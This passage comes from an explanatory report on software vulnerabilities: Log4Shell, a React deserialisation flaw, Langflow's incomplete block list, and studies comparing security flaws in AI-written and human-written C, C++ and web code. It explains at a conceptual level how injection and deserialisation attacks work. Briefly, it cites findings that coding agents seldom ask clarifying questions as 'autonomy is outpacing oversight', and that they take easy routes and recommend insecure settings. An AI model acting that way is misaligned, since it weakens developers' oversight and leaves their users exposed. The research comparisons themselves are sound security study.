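Counts like this probably overstate the number of real attacks, because researchers were also scanning for vulnerable servers and the Cyber Safety Review Board found the two kinds of traffic hard to tell apart. Akamai, a company similar to Cloudflare, attributed about 57% of the activity it saw in the first week to known malicious actors. By July 2022 the board had concluded, somewhat to its surprise, that there had been less exploitation than many experts predicted, and it knew of no significant attacks on critical infrastructure. This conclusion is tentative, because many organisations did not collect information on Log4j attacks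 and nobody had authoritative figures. The response still took a lot of work, including 33,000 hours at one US cabinet department.

The inquiry expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. According to Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk*, developers downloaded Log4j nearly 300 million times in 2025 from Maven Central, the main public store of Java packages. About 40 million of those downloads (13%) still contained Log4Shell. One project can download the same package many times, so these figures don't measure the number of vulnerable servers, but they show that many projects had not moved to a safe version after almost four years.

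### Loading saved objects and the React flaw

Programs often need to save objects or send them to another machine. Serialisation turns an object into a series of bytes, and deserialisation rebuilds it. Simple formats such as JSON can describe only plain data, such as numbers, text and lists. Other formats also record each object's type, and rebuilding an object from them may run code.

A Python pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, which can include importing and calling functions. Loading a pickle from a stranger is therefore about as dangerous as passing the stranger's text to `exec`. In Java's built-in format for saving objects, the data specifies which classes to create objects from, and Java runs any code those classes contain for restoring their objects. An attacker normally can't add a new class this way, but may find several among the thousands in a large application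 whose code, run in a particular order, executes a command. In both languages, checking the object after loading it is too late because the code has already run.

A flaw in React, a popular JavaScript library for building web pages, became public in December 2025 as CVE-2025-55182. React's Server Components feature runs parts of an application on the server, and a related feature lets the visitor's browser call functions there. React turns each call into a web request and converts it back into a function call on the server. According to React's advisory (2025), an attacker could, without logging in, run code on the server by sending a malicious request. *Critical Security Vulnerability in React Server Components* (CERT-EU, 2025), from the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, attributes the flaw to unsafe deserialisation.

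An application could have this flaw even if its developers wrote no deserialisation code, because several frameworks, including the widely used Next.js, bundled or depended on the vulnerable packages. An application that supported Server Components could be vulnerable even if it defined no functions for browsers to call. Applications whose React code ran only in the browser were unaffected.

Lachlan Davidson, a security researcher, reported the flaw on November 29, and the React team published a fix and an advisory on December 3. The advisory contains no figures on attacks. Like Log4Shell, the flaw had a severity score of 10.0, the highest possible. On December 11 a second notice from React (2025) described further flaws in the same packages, which could disable a server or expose its source code. The versions that fixed the first flaw had these flaws too, so developers who had just updated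 had to update again.

### Why escaping and block lists fail more often

Escaping can work, but the rules differ between SQL, HTML and the shell, and even between parts of one query. In SQL, two apostrophes in a row inside quoted text stand for one, so a program can turn O'Brien into O''Brien before joining the strings. But an account number in a query usually has no apostrophes around it, so a visitor can add SQL after the number without typing an apostrophe, and escaping apostrophes doesn't prevent this.

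Escaping is also hard to check, because reviewers have to trace each value back through the program to see whether someone escaped it, and for which interpreter. Programmers can also forget to use parameters, but a reviewer can often spot this from the line that runs the query, because the query should be a fixed string. Automatic tools can make the same check, and some companies reject any code that fails it.

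A block list, which rejects input that contains known dangerous text, has to be complete, and this is very difficult because most languages offer many ways to write the same instruction. A list strict enough to be of much use may also reject legitimate input, such as the surname O'Brien, which contains an apostrophe. Each new feature in the product can make the list incomplete again.

Langflow's block list was meant to keep components that run code out of public workflows, but IBM's *Langflow is affected by remote code execution, denial of service, path traversal* (2026), a July bulletin, reports that the list omitted several. Attackers without an account could therefore run code on the server through the same public feature as in the March flaw. IBM gave the new flaw a severity score of 8.1 out of 10 and advised users to upgrade to version 1.10.2. An allow list, which names the permitted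 components and rejects all others, would have been safer, because a forgotten entry stops a legitimate component from working and users report the problem.

Log4j's maintainers first restricted the dangerous feature and then removed it. Version 2.15.0 turned off lookups in log messages by default and limited JNDI's directory lookups to the local machine, but some unusual configurations remained vulnerable. The Apache Software Foundation at first described the remaining risk as denial of service, in which an attacker makes a program unavailable, but the Cyber Safety Review Board later listed it as remote code execution. Version 2.16.0 removed message lookups, according to *CVE-2021-44228*, an entry in the Debian operating system's security tracker.

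Langflow's developers cannot remove the feature that runs code, because users need it to build their own components. A product like this has to control who may submit code and use a sandbox to limit what the code can do, and a login provides only the first protection. Horizon3.ai noted that after the 2025 fix, an ordinary user could still use the original flaw to gain administrator powers, although Langflow already gave such users other ways to do so.

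## Three views of what AI assistance does to these flaws

Programmers wrote the flaws in `fingerd` and Log4j long before AI tools could write useful code. Some security specialists expect AI to repeat people's mistakes and increase the number of flaws. Others expect it to write code at least as safe as people's and to help repair old code. A third group thinks the programming language and its libraries matter more than whether a person or an AI writes the code. Some specialists hold parts of more than one view.

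### AI inherits flaws and adds more

Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of Veracode, which sells code-scanning tools, argued for inheritance at a security conference in 2024. He said that language models write code the way software developers do, and that "developers don't write secure code" (SC Media, 2024).

A model learns to produce code that resembles the code it was trained on, much of which comes from public repositories. If most public examples of a task leave out a check, as tutorials often do to keep the example short, the model will tend to leave it out too. It may also reproduce a function that was safe only because its original program checked the length elsewhere.

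Outsiders usually can't inspect the training data of commercial models, but some collections are public. *Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) examined one of these, The Stack v2, by matching its nearly 583 million distinct files to an archive of almost all public projects and looking for files that were later corrected. About 17% of the files had a newer version, and about 17% of those newer versions fixed bugs. Even the deduplicated collection contained code vulnerable to 6,947 known CVEs. The method relies on keywords in commit messages, so it will mislabel some files, and it misses any flaw that nobody has fixed. It could miss many such flaws, since 58% of the files had never changed after they were created, probably because few people used them.

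Jahanshahi and Mockus also argue that a model in effect copies code, bugs included, and obscures where it came from. When maintainers fix a flaw in a library, projects that use the library can install the new version. Projects that pasted in the code don't get the fix automatically. A search may find those copies, but code that a model has reworded is much harder to trace.

None of this proves that flawed training data causes flawed output. Xia and Alalfi (2025) tested the link directly in *Taught by the Flawed*. They took 113,811 public Python functions, used a static analyser to remove the 6,965 (about 6%) that triggered security warnings, and trained one model on the full set and another on the filtered set. Both models wrote mostly broken code, so Xia and Alalfi could not judge security on most of the five test tasks. One exception was a task to look up a user in a database. The model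 trained on the full set inserted the name into the query string, while the model trained on the filtered set used parameters, although its query also needed repairs. Xia and Alalfi call their evidence weak, and a difference on one task could easily be chance.

The 6% figure was lower than they had expected, and it includes some false alarms. But it is an average over all functions, most of which probably never build a query or run a command. The share with flaws may be much higher among those that do.

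Later training may not remove the insecure habits a model has learned. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) calls correcting deeply embedded ones an "uphill battle". *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) reports that a flawed way of handling file paths, common in public code, also appeared in most answers from popular chatbots, even when the prompt asked for secure code.

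AI-written code can also inherit flaws from the repository it is added to. Sun and colleagues conclude that agents use existing flaws as templates for new ones. They warn that codebases could become steadily less secure unless developers keep fixing the flaws, because each copied flaw gives the next agent another example to copy. This decline is a prediction, since their experiments tested only single contributions.

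The case for amplification also depends on volume and review. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* estimates that AI produces roughly half of committed code in organisations that have adopted the tools, and argues that security programmes are not keeping up. Many teams were already behind. According to SC Media, Wysopal said in 2024 that only about 20% of applications had more than 10% of their security flaws fixed each month, on average.

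Review may also become less effective. Veracode's *AI, Application Security, and the Illusion of Control* argues that developers under deadline pressure accept working code they don't fully understand, and that teams gradually lose practice at spotting mistakes. Models also leave out "boring" controls such as input validation because they lack information about a company's rules on who may see what. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of developers' real sessions with coding agents, warns that "autonomy is outpacing oversight" and reports that agents such as Claude Code stopped to ask a clarifying question in only 3% of turns.

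Benjamin Livshits of Imperial College London goes further than Wysopal's 2024 remark. His paper *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) cites studies that found more flaws in AI code than in human code, and calls vulnerabilities "a systematic failure mode of AI-assisted code generation".

### AI is no worse than people and may leave code safer

Wysopal's remark can also support the opposite conclusion. If AI writes code as developers do, and developers write insecure code, then replacing developers with AI may change little. ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses* reports that Richard Horne, chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), has called manually produced software "consistently vulnerable" and the chance to disrupt it "a huge opportunity". "Vibe coding" here means AI-assisted software development, although many people use the term only for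 accepting the AI's code with little or no review.

Horne's support is conditional. In a March 2026 speech, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*, Horne called for the rapid development of safeguards so that AI coding tools would become "a net positive for security". The Record's *Vibe coding could reshape SaaS industry and add security risks* reports that Horne also saw a risk that AI tools would simply continue the production of insecure software. In a blog post covered by Computer Weekly, the NCSC's technical leaders called AI-written code an intolerable risk for many organisations today, but thought it could eventually be more locked down than any earlier software.

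Defenders of the tools can also object to how researchers measure them. In summer 2026, Veracode (2026) reported that models failed nearly 44% of its security tasks when the prompt gave no security guidance. People given the same prompts might also fail many of the tasks. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) points out that benchmark studies typically lack a matching set of human-written code, and that direct comparisons between human and AI code are narrower. Experiments with programmers have not settled the matter either. According to *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), two early experiments, led by Perry and Sandoval respectively, reached partly conflicting conclusions.

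The same objection applies to inheritance. People also learn from flawed examples and copy unsafe code from nearby files, so a study that finds AI copying such code needs to be compared with how much people would have copied. Not every study finds that insecure examples make models' code less secure. *SoK* (2025), a review of security issues in AI coding tools, reports minimal amplification when researchers showed models vulnerable functions instead of corrected ones.

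Newer models also do better. In October 2026, Veracode (2026) reported an average pass rate of 62%, up from 56% in the summer, and 73% for the two best models. Ten days earlier, Wysopal (2026) was still arguing for amplification in *Why AI coding is widening the software security gap*. AI companies can also correct a habit in a way that employers can't. Many C programmers kept using `gets` although they knew it was dangerous, whereas a company that trains a model to avoid a function changes the code of everyone who uses the new version. The company can also spread a bad habit just as widely.

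The boldest form of this view concerns old code. In Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, argues that makers of critical software have until now fought attackers to a draw. They knew they could not find every flaw, so they tried to make attacks too expensive for most criminals. Holley thinks that with AI, defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively", because "the defects are finite" and it will become possible to find them all.

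In Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier agrees that the technology favours defenders if they can patch their software and get the patches to users quickly. (A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers could use before the software's makers have a fix.) SC Media UK's *AI coding tools must not propagate vulnerabilities, says NCSC head* (2026) describes the NCSC's similar hope that AI could strengthen legacy applications that organisations have neglected.

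Schneier's condition is hard to meet. SRLabs, a security consultancy, argues that a count of discovered flaws does not measure outcomes. For an open-source project, the maintainers have to accept the report, merge a fix and release it, and then users have to install the new version. People do much of this work, so the number of maintainers may limit repairs just as the number of reviewers limits checks on new code. Livshits also doubts that AI checkers will find the rare flaws that matter most.

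Firefox has a large security team and updates itself on most users' machines. A small library with one volunteer maintainer has neither advantage, and many projects had not adopted even Log4j's fix after four years.

### The language and its libraries matter more than the author

In the arguments about training data and human habits, whether a flaw gets into the code depends on the author. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) describes an approach called Safe Coding, which aims to remove that dependence by building security rules into programming languages, automatic code checks and library interfaces. Ordinary Rust code can't write past the end of an array, whether a person or a model wrote it. Similarly, a database library can accept only fixed query text and reject queries built by joining strings. The post does not discuss AI, but its argument does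 not depend on who writes the code.

Google divides the history of defences against memory errors into four generations. Companies first patched flaws after someone reported them, then added protections such as stack canaries, and then searched for flaws with sanitizers and fuzzing. All three approaches need constant work and leave doubt about which flaws remain, since people have found flaws even in heavily fuzzed programs. The fourth generation prevents flaws, which lets a team state what its code cannot do. In this scheme, AI bug-finding is a better version of the third generation. It may find far more flaws than fuzzing, but it can't guarantee that none remain.

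A company can take this approach without rewriting all its old code. Google argues that most memory-safety flaws are in new or recently changed code, because people gradually find and fix the older ones. It estimates that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities for its size than new code. Choosing a safe language for new code would therefore prevent most future flaws, and would matter even more if AI greatly increases the amount of new code. However, the estimates are based on flaws that people had already found, so the difference will turn out to be smaller if AI searches uncover many more in old code.

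Government agencies make a similar case. Google quotes CISA's call to end the "vicious cycle of constantly creating and applying fixes" by designing products to be secure from the start. The White House has said in a report that adopting memory-safe languages is among the most effective steps software and hardware makers can take. The Shape of Code, a sceptical blog, traces this statement to *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps*, a report published two months earlier. It suggests that the White House report was a rallying call to executives who know little about writing software.

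Others apply the idea directly to AI. Gautam Koul of the consultancy Thoughtworks argues that telling an AI to "be secure" is not enough, because agents tend to take the easiest route and recommend insecure settings. *The VibeSec Reckoning* (Koul, 2026) recommends giving people who build software with AI secure-by-default templates and written security guidance for the AI. Livshits would put the rules into code generation, so that a model could not, for example, produce an array access without a bounds check. The NCSC has asked how fixed controls, "rather than expecting an AI to limit another AI", could restrict what a program does even when its code is bad.

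This view's main weakness is that such rules cover only what someone can state in advance. A compiler can check an array's length, but not whether an employee should be allowed to read a particular customer's invoices. The language's guarantees also do not cover `unsafe` blocks or old C libraries, whether a person or an AI writes the code.

### Flaws per line and flaws in total

People who warn about amplification often have the total number of flaws in mind, while people who defend AI tools often mean the number per line. Both can be right about the same project, as an invented example shows:

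| Author | Lines written per month | Flaws per 1,000 lines | New flaws per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 1 | 10 |
| AI | 40,000 | 0.5 | 20 |

The AI's code has fewer flaws per line, but the codebase still gains twice as many flaws. To keep the number of new flaws the same, the AI would have to introduce only one per 4,000 lines, a quarter of the human rate.

Whether the team is worse off depends partly on what the extra lines do. If they provide four times as many features, each feature has half as many flaws as before, though attackers have more flaws to exploit overall. If the AI needs four times as many lines for the same features, those features have twice as many flaws. The extra lines also count only if developers keep them. *SWE-chat* found that only about 60% of the code that agents wrote survived into commits, the saved changes in a project's history, so counting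 everything the agents produced would overstate the volume.

Suppose the team's reviewers can read 15,000 lines carefully in a month. They could check all the code that people wrote, but less than two-fifths of the AI's code. Suppose the team also uses AI to find and fix 15 old flaws a month that people would have missed. The total then rises by only five a month, compared with ten when people did all the work. But the old flaws will eventually run out, while the team keeps adding new ones every month. Holley's hope of finding all the defects therefore also depends on how many flaws developers and their tools add, and whether searches catch those too.

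Research figures suggest that more code meant more flaws even without a higher flaw rate. ITPro cites NCSC research that found the number of defects per line stayed broadly constant while the amount of source code in systems doubled every 42 months on average. At that growth rate, about 22% a year, defects per line would have to fall by about 18% a year to keep the total from rising. The article does not give AI's share of the growth.

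### Questions on which the views disagree

The three views lead to different expectations on five questions that researchers can test.

| Question | AI inherits and amplifies flaws | AI is no worse and may help | Language and libraries matter more |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does AI's flaw rate compare with people's? | Similar or higher, and not low enough to offset the extra code | Similar or lower, and falling with newer models | The language and interface make more difference than the author |
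| What effect does insecure existing code have? | Agents copy its flaws and create more examples to copy | Little more than it has on people, and AI can help repair it | Little, where the compiler or library rejects the unsafe pattern |
| What appears in real software? | A growing number of flaws from AI-written code | Many old flaws found and fixed, with no unusual rise in new ones | Memory errors mainly in memory-unsafe code and injection mainly where programs join strings, whoever wrote them |
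| Do instructions and checks work? | Only partly, and reviewers can't keep up | Yes, increasingly well | They help, but only enforced rules exclude a whole type of flaw |
| Does changing the language work? | It prevents memory errors, but other flaws still grow with volume | It helps, but repairing existing code brings quicker gains | Yes, for the flaws that the language or library rules out |

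## Memory errors in C and C++ written by AI and by people

A fair comparison of memory errors in AI-written and human-written code requires both to be written for the same tasks. Only a few studies of C and C++ do this, and their results depend on how errors are detected. The most thorough study found that AI-written programs were about twice as likely as human-written ones to go wrong while running. A static analysis tool, which checks code without running it, gave the opposite result.

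### The same contest problems under three kinds of test

Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Safety*, took 851 programming contest problems that already had accepted C++ solutions written by people. They asked three models with downloadable weights (Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B) to solve each problem three times, and did not mention security. The resulting collection, VULBENCH-CPP, has 7,223 AI programs and 1,695 human ones. The human programs come from a 2021 dataset, so probably few were written with AI help.

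| Test | AI programs flagged | Human programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis with Cppcheck | 38% | 45% |
| Static analysis with Clang-Tidy | 30% | 59% |
| Sanitizers (of programs that compiled) | 9.3% | 2.6% |
| Bounded model checking (of programs with a verdict) | 56.9% | 60.1% |

The gap in sanitizer errors narrowed when Mahmud and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of each problem and the share of tests each program passed, but the odds of an error were still 2.15 times as high for AI code as for human code (95% confidence interval 1.52 to 3.03). Random variation between rounds of answers doesn't explain this, since each model's error rate varied by less than two percentage points across its three sets of solutions. On a sample of problems, the rate was 16.8% with the original prompt and 12.9% when two clean human solutions were added as examples, a difference that could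 be due to chance.

More than half of the AI programs with sanitizer errors had an integer overflow, a calculation whose result doesn't fit in its variable. This usually produces a wrong answer, and it corrupts memory only if the program then uses the result as a size or a position. Actual memory errors were less common. About 157 of the 6,580 AI programs that compiled wrote past the end of a heap buffer, compared with about 4 of the 1,665 human ones. Out-of-bounds reads were more common in human code (1.2% against 0.8%). Together, all the buffer overflows, out-of-bounds reads and uses after free come to roughly 3.4 per 100 AI programs and 1.5 per 100 human programs, before any adjustment.

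The comparison also favours people, because the contests had already accepted their programs, while the AI programs were unchecked first attempts. Only 19% of the AI programs passed all the public tests, against 75% of the human ones. Of the 614 AI programs with sanitizer errors, 600 had failed at least one test. Among programs that passed every test, the sanitizers flagged 14 of 764 by AI (1.8%) and 27 of 748 by people (3.6%). This doesn't show that AI writes safer code, because the AI programs that passed are a small share of the total and probably solved easier problems. But discarding every program that failed a test would have removed nearly all the faulty AI programs. The twofold gap therefore describes unchecked output better than code that a careful team would keep.

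### Why the tests disagree

Cppcheck mostly warned about code quality, such as values that a program stores but never uses. Longer programs had more warnings, whether AI or people wrote them. For programs of equal length, the odds of a Cppcheck warning were about a third lower for AI code. This is weak evidence about security, but a company that relied only on static analysis would see no reason to treat these models' code with extra care.

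The model checker, ESBMC, allows input to have any value, including values the contest rules forbid. One AI program read a number *n* and later calculated *n* − 1. ESBMC reported an overflow for *n* = −2,147,483,648, the lowest number an ordinary `int` can hold. The problem doesn't allow that input, and a real run would not reach the subtraction because the program first tries to create a `vector` with *n* items, which fails for a negative *n*. Arithmetic overflows accounted for 61% of the programs ESBMC flagged, and many of its examples used forbidden inputs.

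Sanitizers, unlike ESBMC, can check a program for as long as it runs. Another AI-written program counted the steps of a long calculation. In three of its eight tests, the calculation took more than two billion steps and the counter overflowed. The sanitizer reported the overflow each time. ESBMC checked only the first ten iterations of each loop and reported that the program had no errors.

ESBMC also reached a verdict on 59% of the human programs but only 33% to 39% of each model's, so its results cover different samples of the two groups. At first it could not parse 90% of the human programs, largely because contest programmers often load the whole C++ standard library through a single header that ESBMC doesn't support. Mahmud and colleagues edited the programs to fix this, but many analyses still timed out. Of the 657 programs with a sanitizer error, ESBMC flagged 120, cleared 99 and reached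 no verdict on the other 438.

The sanitizer result deserves more weight because every error it counts occurred on a test input for the problem. The ESBMC result is most useful as a warning about studies without human-written code for comparison. Mahmud and colleagues cite two earlier studies that ran ESBMC on AI-written C programs and classed 51% and at least 62% of them as vulnerable. With somewhat different settings, the same tool flagged 60% of the contest programs written by people. A high rate from this kind of test may therefore reflect the test, or C and C++, more than AI.

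### Missing overflow checks and the word "proven"

Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, also reported high rates without a human comparison. They sent 500 requests to each of seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and an automated analyser flagged 55.8% of the 3,500 answers. The rates ranged from 48.4% for Gemini to 62.4% for GPT-4o. The analyser comes from Cobalt AI, a company Blain and Noiseux founded.

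The rates varied more between kinds of task than between models. The analyser flagged 87% of the answers to requests about integer arithmetic, 67% of those about memory allocation, 56% of those about input handling, 44% of those about authentication and 25% of those about cryptography. The overall figure is an average of all five, so it depends on how many requests of each kind the researchers included.

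The paper calls 1,055 of the flaws "formally proven"; the others only matched a suspicious pattern. A typical proven flaw is `malloc(n * sizeof(int))` without a check on *n*, the allocation mistake explained earlier. The analyser uses a solver to find a 32-bit value of *n* that makes the multiplication overflow, such as 2³⁰ + 1. This is a valid proof about 32-bit multiplication, but it doesn't show that anyone can get that value into the program. On a typical 64-bit machine, the multiplication wouldn't overflow with that value. The solver would also give the same result for every unchecked line of this form, so many of the 1,055 proofs are probably the same proof.

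Blain and Noiseux tried to trigger seven selected flaws by running code, and six attempts worked. Four of the seven flaws involved memory in C. In three of those tests, the program accessed memory outside a buffer, and in the fourth it requested more memory than the sanitizer allows. The researchers wrote the test programs themselves and fed in the solver's values, so the runs confirm that such values cause errors but don't show whether an attacker could supply them.

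The missing check is still a weakness, because someone may later reuse the function in a program that accepts huge values of *n*. But it isn't unique to AI. Blain and Noiseux suggest that models omit the check because most C code on the internet omits it. If they are right, the people who wrote that code would also have done badly on these requests.

They ran three further experiments on an earlier set of 50 requests and five models. In the first, they told the models to follow security best practice and to guard against integer overflow. The average rate of flagged answers fell only from 64.8% to 60.8%, and the rate for memory allocation hardly changed. The changes for single models ranged from a rise of 2 points to a fall of 12, but each model gave just 50 answers, so these are differences of one to six answers. The result for memory allocation is more informative, because they had specifically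 warned the models about integer overflow, the mistake the models kept making there.

The second experiment tested other companies' analysers. Six common tools, including CodeQL and Cppcheck, caught only two of the 90 flaws that the solver had proved in this set, and both warnings were about a different function. Blain and Noiseux conclude that such tools can't detect this kind of overflow. The tools may also apply a stricter definition of a flaw. CodeQL's overflow rules, for instance, generally look for a route from outside input to the calculation. Of the 90 proven flaws, 22 were in Python, whose ordinary integers grow as needed instead of wrapping around. Blain and Noiseux do not explain what the solver had proved about those programs.

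In the third experiment, the models reviewed their own code for vulnerabilities and recognised 70 of 89 proven flaws (79%). Blain and Noiseux infer that models have knowledge of these flaws but don't apply it when writing code. But the experiment included no safe code, so a model that flagged everything as vulnerable would have scored 100%. Models do raise false alarms. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, an article about a separate study, describes models that reported several types of vulnerability in one harmless line that wrote a message to an error log.

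Other studies without a human comparison used weaker models, or requests that steer models towards a flaw. *LLM-CSEC* (Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan, 2025) tested ten models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and several small open ones, on 84 requests derived from the CWE catalogue's entries for C and C++. One request was for a program that stores a password in a buffer and then clears it. The obvious solution can leave the password in memory, because a compiler may remove the clearing step if nothing reads the buffer again. The study used only static analysis to find weaknesses and called their number "concerning". *Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code* (Sriram, Pradhan and Saha, 2026) found security defects in 49% of the C programs by one small model, CodeLlama 7B, and 35% of those by an even smaller one, DeepSeek Coder 1.3B. DeepSeek Coder's programs failed to compile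 42% of the time, which suggests that it is much weaker than the tools professionals use.

### Comparisons in which people do no better

The oldest evidence that AI help makes little difference comes from *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022), an experiment in which 58 students wrote a shopping-list program in C. Half of them, chosen at random, received suggestions from an early OpenAI model. Three researchers read every submission without knowing which group it came from. Students with AI had 2.21 severe flaws per function that compiled, compared with 2.09 for students without it. Per line of code, the AI group did slightly better on average, and a statistical test ruled out a rate more than 10% worse than the other group's. Among functions that also passed their tests, the evidence against a difference that large fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

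The groups differed more in their total number of severe flaws. The AI group produced 204 functions that compiled, with 451 severe flaws, while the other group produced 139 functions with 290 flaws. The groups were about the same size, but the AI group had 56% more flaws, almost entirely because it completed more code. The extra functions were also work that the other students had not finished.

Sandoval and colleagues found that about 36% of the AI group's flaws came from suggestions that the students had accepted. Accepted suggestions made up about 34% of the code, so the model and the students introduced flaws at nearly the same rate. Use-after-free errors were more common in the AI group, mainly because students stored the address of an item's name instead of copying the name, whose memory could later be freed. The model often suggested this mistake first, and it kept suggesting the mistake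 once it was in the file. One student received 69 suggestions that contained it and accepted five.

*Lost at C* concluded that AI help had a small effect on security, though some later papers, including those by Mahmud and colleagues and by Blain and Noiseux, cite it as evidence that AI help makes code less secure. The experiment mainly shows what was true of students and AI in 2022, because the model it used is now several generations old and completed only short stretches of code.

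In *Human vs AI*, Lee, Ju and colleagues at Korea University (2026) put 113 questions about C from the forum Stack Overflow to three newer models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the questions were posted after the models' training data ended. The researchers asked each model every question three times and compared its code with the answers that the askers had accepted. They counted calls to risky library functions, such as `strcpy` and `memcpy`, and used three static analysers to judge which calls were dangerous. The last column below is the product of the first two.

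| Author | Risky calls per 1,000 lines | Share judged dangerous | Dangerous calls per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow users | 19 | 54% | about 10 |
| GPT-5 | 31 | 34% | about 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25 | 42% | about 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 44% | about 12 |

The models used risky functions more often, but people used them more dangerously, so the two effects nearly cancel out. (One sentence in the paper says that people used risky functions more often, but this contradicts its figures and abstract.) The models' code contained more than three times as many dangerous calls per answer, because the researchers asked for complete programs and people often posted fragments. The human figures come from only 31 dangerous calls, and the list of risky functions includes some that have little to do with memory, such as those that open files.

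Lee and colleagues also gave GPT-5 specific advice about each risky function and asked it to revise its code. The number of files with a dangerous `strcpy` fell from nine to two, but the number with a dangerous `read`, which has no simple replacement, fell only from 13 to 12.

The largest comparison found more high-severity warnings in C code written by people than in code written by AI models. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* took 280,518 C functions from public projects and had three models write new versions from descriptions of the functions. A static analyser gave 13,565 high-severity warnings for the human functions and between 5,941 and 11,491 for each model's versions. The models' versions had 23% to 51% fewer warnings about classic buffer overflows. But every model's code had more warnings than the human code about race conditions, in which a file changes between a check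 and its use, and two models' code had about twice as many warnings about shell commands.

Much of the models' apparent advantage may come from writing less code. Their functions were roughly half as long as the human ones, and the study did not test whether they worked. Qwen, the model with the fewest findings, left 16% of its C functions empty or unreadable to the analyser. The human functions also came from mature projects and probably had to handle cases that a one-paragraph description leaves out.

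Code from real ChatGPT conversations had a lower rate of flaws than code in most laboratory tests. In *Secure Coding with AI*, Belozerov, Barclay and Sami (2025) scanned 2,315 snippets of C, C++ and C# (a mostly memory-safe language) that developers had exchanged with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Static analysers raised warnings in 114 files, and the researchers confirmed 56 vulnerabilities in 48 of them, about 2% of the snippets. Of these vulnerabilities, 25 were in code written by users and 31 in code written by the models.

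Belozerov and colleagues conclude that AI code is about as likely as developers' code to be vulnerable, but the counts alone can't establish this. If the model wrote most of the snippets, as seems likely in a conversation with a chatbot, its 31 flaws could mean a much lower rate than the users' 25. An earlier round of the study found 10 flaws in users' code and 22 in the model's, so the split also depends on which warnings the reviewers confirm. The 2% figure is probably too low, since the researchers checked only code that a scanner had flagged, and many snippets were fragments. Laboratory rates are probably too high, since early tests, according to *Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, often gave the model partly vulnerable code to complete.

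### Older models and short programs

Most of these studies tested models that were already behind the best ones when the results appeared. The newest model compared directly with people on C is Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* tested it on 200 C tasks that had caused trouble for earlier models. The analyser reported high-severity findings in 14% of Claude's answers and 15% of the human versions. It reported at least one finding of any severity in 46.5% of Claude's answers and 40% of the human ones, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Claude was close to the human level on memory errors, and most of its extra findings were other flaws, such as race conditions. Its functions were also closer to human length, averaging 79%, so missing code is a less likely explanation for the similar results.

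A small student project also suggests that recent models handle memory fairly well. Richards-Perhatch, Milander and colleagues, in *Analyzing Vulnerabilities of Code Generated By LLMs*, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Kimi for six C programs each and checked them with Cppcheck and with Valgrind, a tool that monitors how a running program uses memory. They found no buffer overflows and only one memory leak. Integer overflows and careless handling of leftover input were more common. With so few programs, the project could have missed even a fairly common error.

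Results on harder tests are much less reassuring. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (October 2026) gave six leading coding agents 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities, and used hidden tests to check whether the code worked and was secure. The best agent produced code that met both conditions in only 25% of tasks. That figure covers seven languages and 24 kinds of weakness, so it is not a rate of memory errors. It does show that good results on short exercises may not carry over to code where experienced programmers have made mistakes.

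Short programs also rarely contain some of the worst memory errors. In VULBENCH-CPP, the sanitizers found a use-after-free in only 0.06% of programs, whether AI or people wrote them, because a contest solution rarely passes memory between distant parts of the code. The most serious OpenSSL flaw of June 2026 occurred because a library released an object that belonged to the application calling it. The contest problems and forum questions are unlikely to lead to a mistake like that. The C and C++ tasks that Sun and colleagues gave to agents inside real projects are closer to the code where such mistakes happen.

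## Injection flaws in web and scripting code written by AI

In short programming tests, AI models now write safe database queries most of the time but usually fail to prevent cross-site scripting. When they write a whole web service, the service often works but contains a flaw that a known attack can exploit. Most of this evidence comes from BaxBench, in which testers attack complete web services, and from Veracode, which scans short pieces of code.

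### Attacks on complete web services

BaxBench, published in 2025, is a set of 392 tasks in which a model writes a backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server. The model writes each of 28 applications once in each of 14 web frameworks, across six programming languages.

*AUTOBAXBUILDER* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model receives a description of an application and a formal list of its endpoints, the web addresses where it accepts requests, and then writes the whole program. The testers run the program in an isolated environment and send ordinary requests to check that it does what the description asks. They also run attacks that security experts wrote for that application, and look for effects such as a leaked file, exposed database records or a sudden rise in memory use. The same attacks can be used on programs in every language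 because they reach the program through web requests. A program succeeds only if it passes all the functional tests and resists all the attacks.

In the first results, from 2025, attacks succeeded on average against more than half of the working programs. Newer models do better. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, was the best model that von Arx and colleagues tested. It wrote working programs for 81% of the tasks and working, secure ones for 60%, so attacks succeeded against about a quarter of its working programs. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because von Arx and colleagues left out attacks that exhaust a server's resources after finding that these often exploited limits not mentioned in the task.

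The most recent scores come from *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (October 2026), a study of ways to give models security requirements. Its baseline runs used BaxBench's 28 applications in the Python frameworks FastAPI and Flask, with no security reminder.

| Baseline run | Working programs (of 28) | Working programs that resisted every attack |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request to the model, FastAPI | 26 | 17 |
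| Coding agent, FastAPI | 23 | 16 |
| Coding agent, Flask | 24 | 18 |

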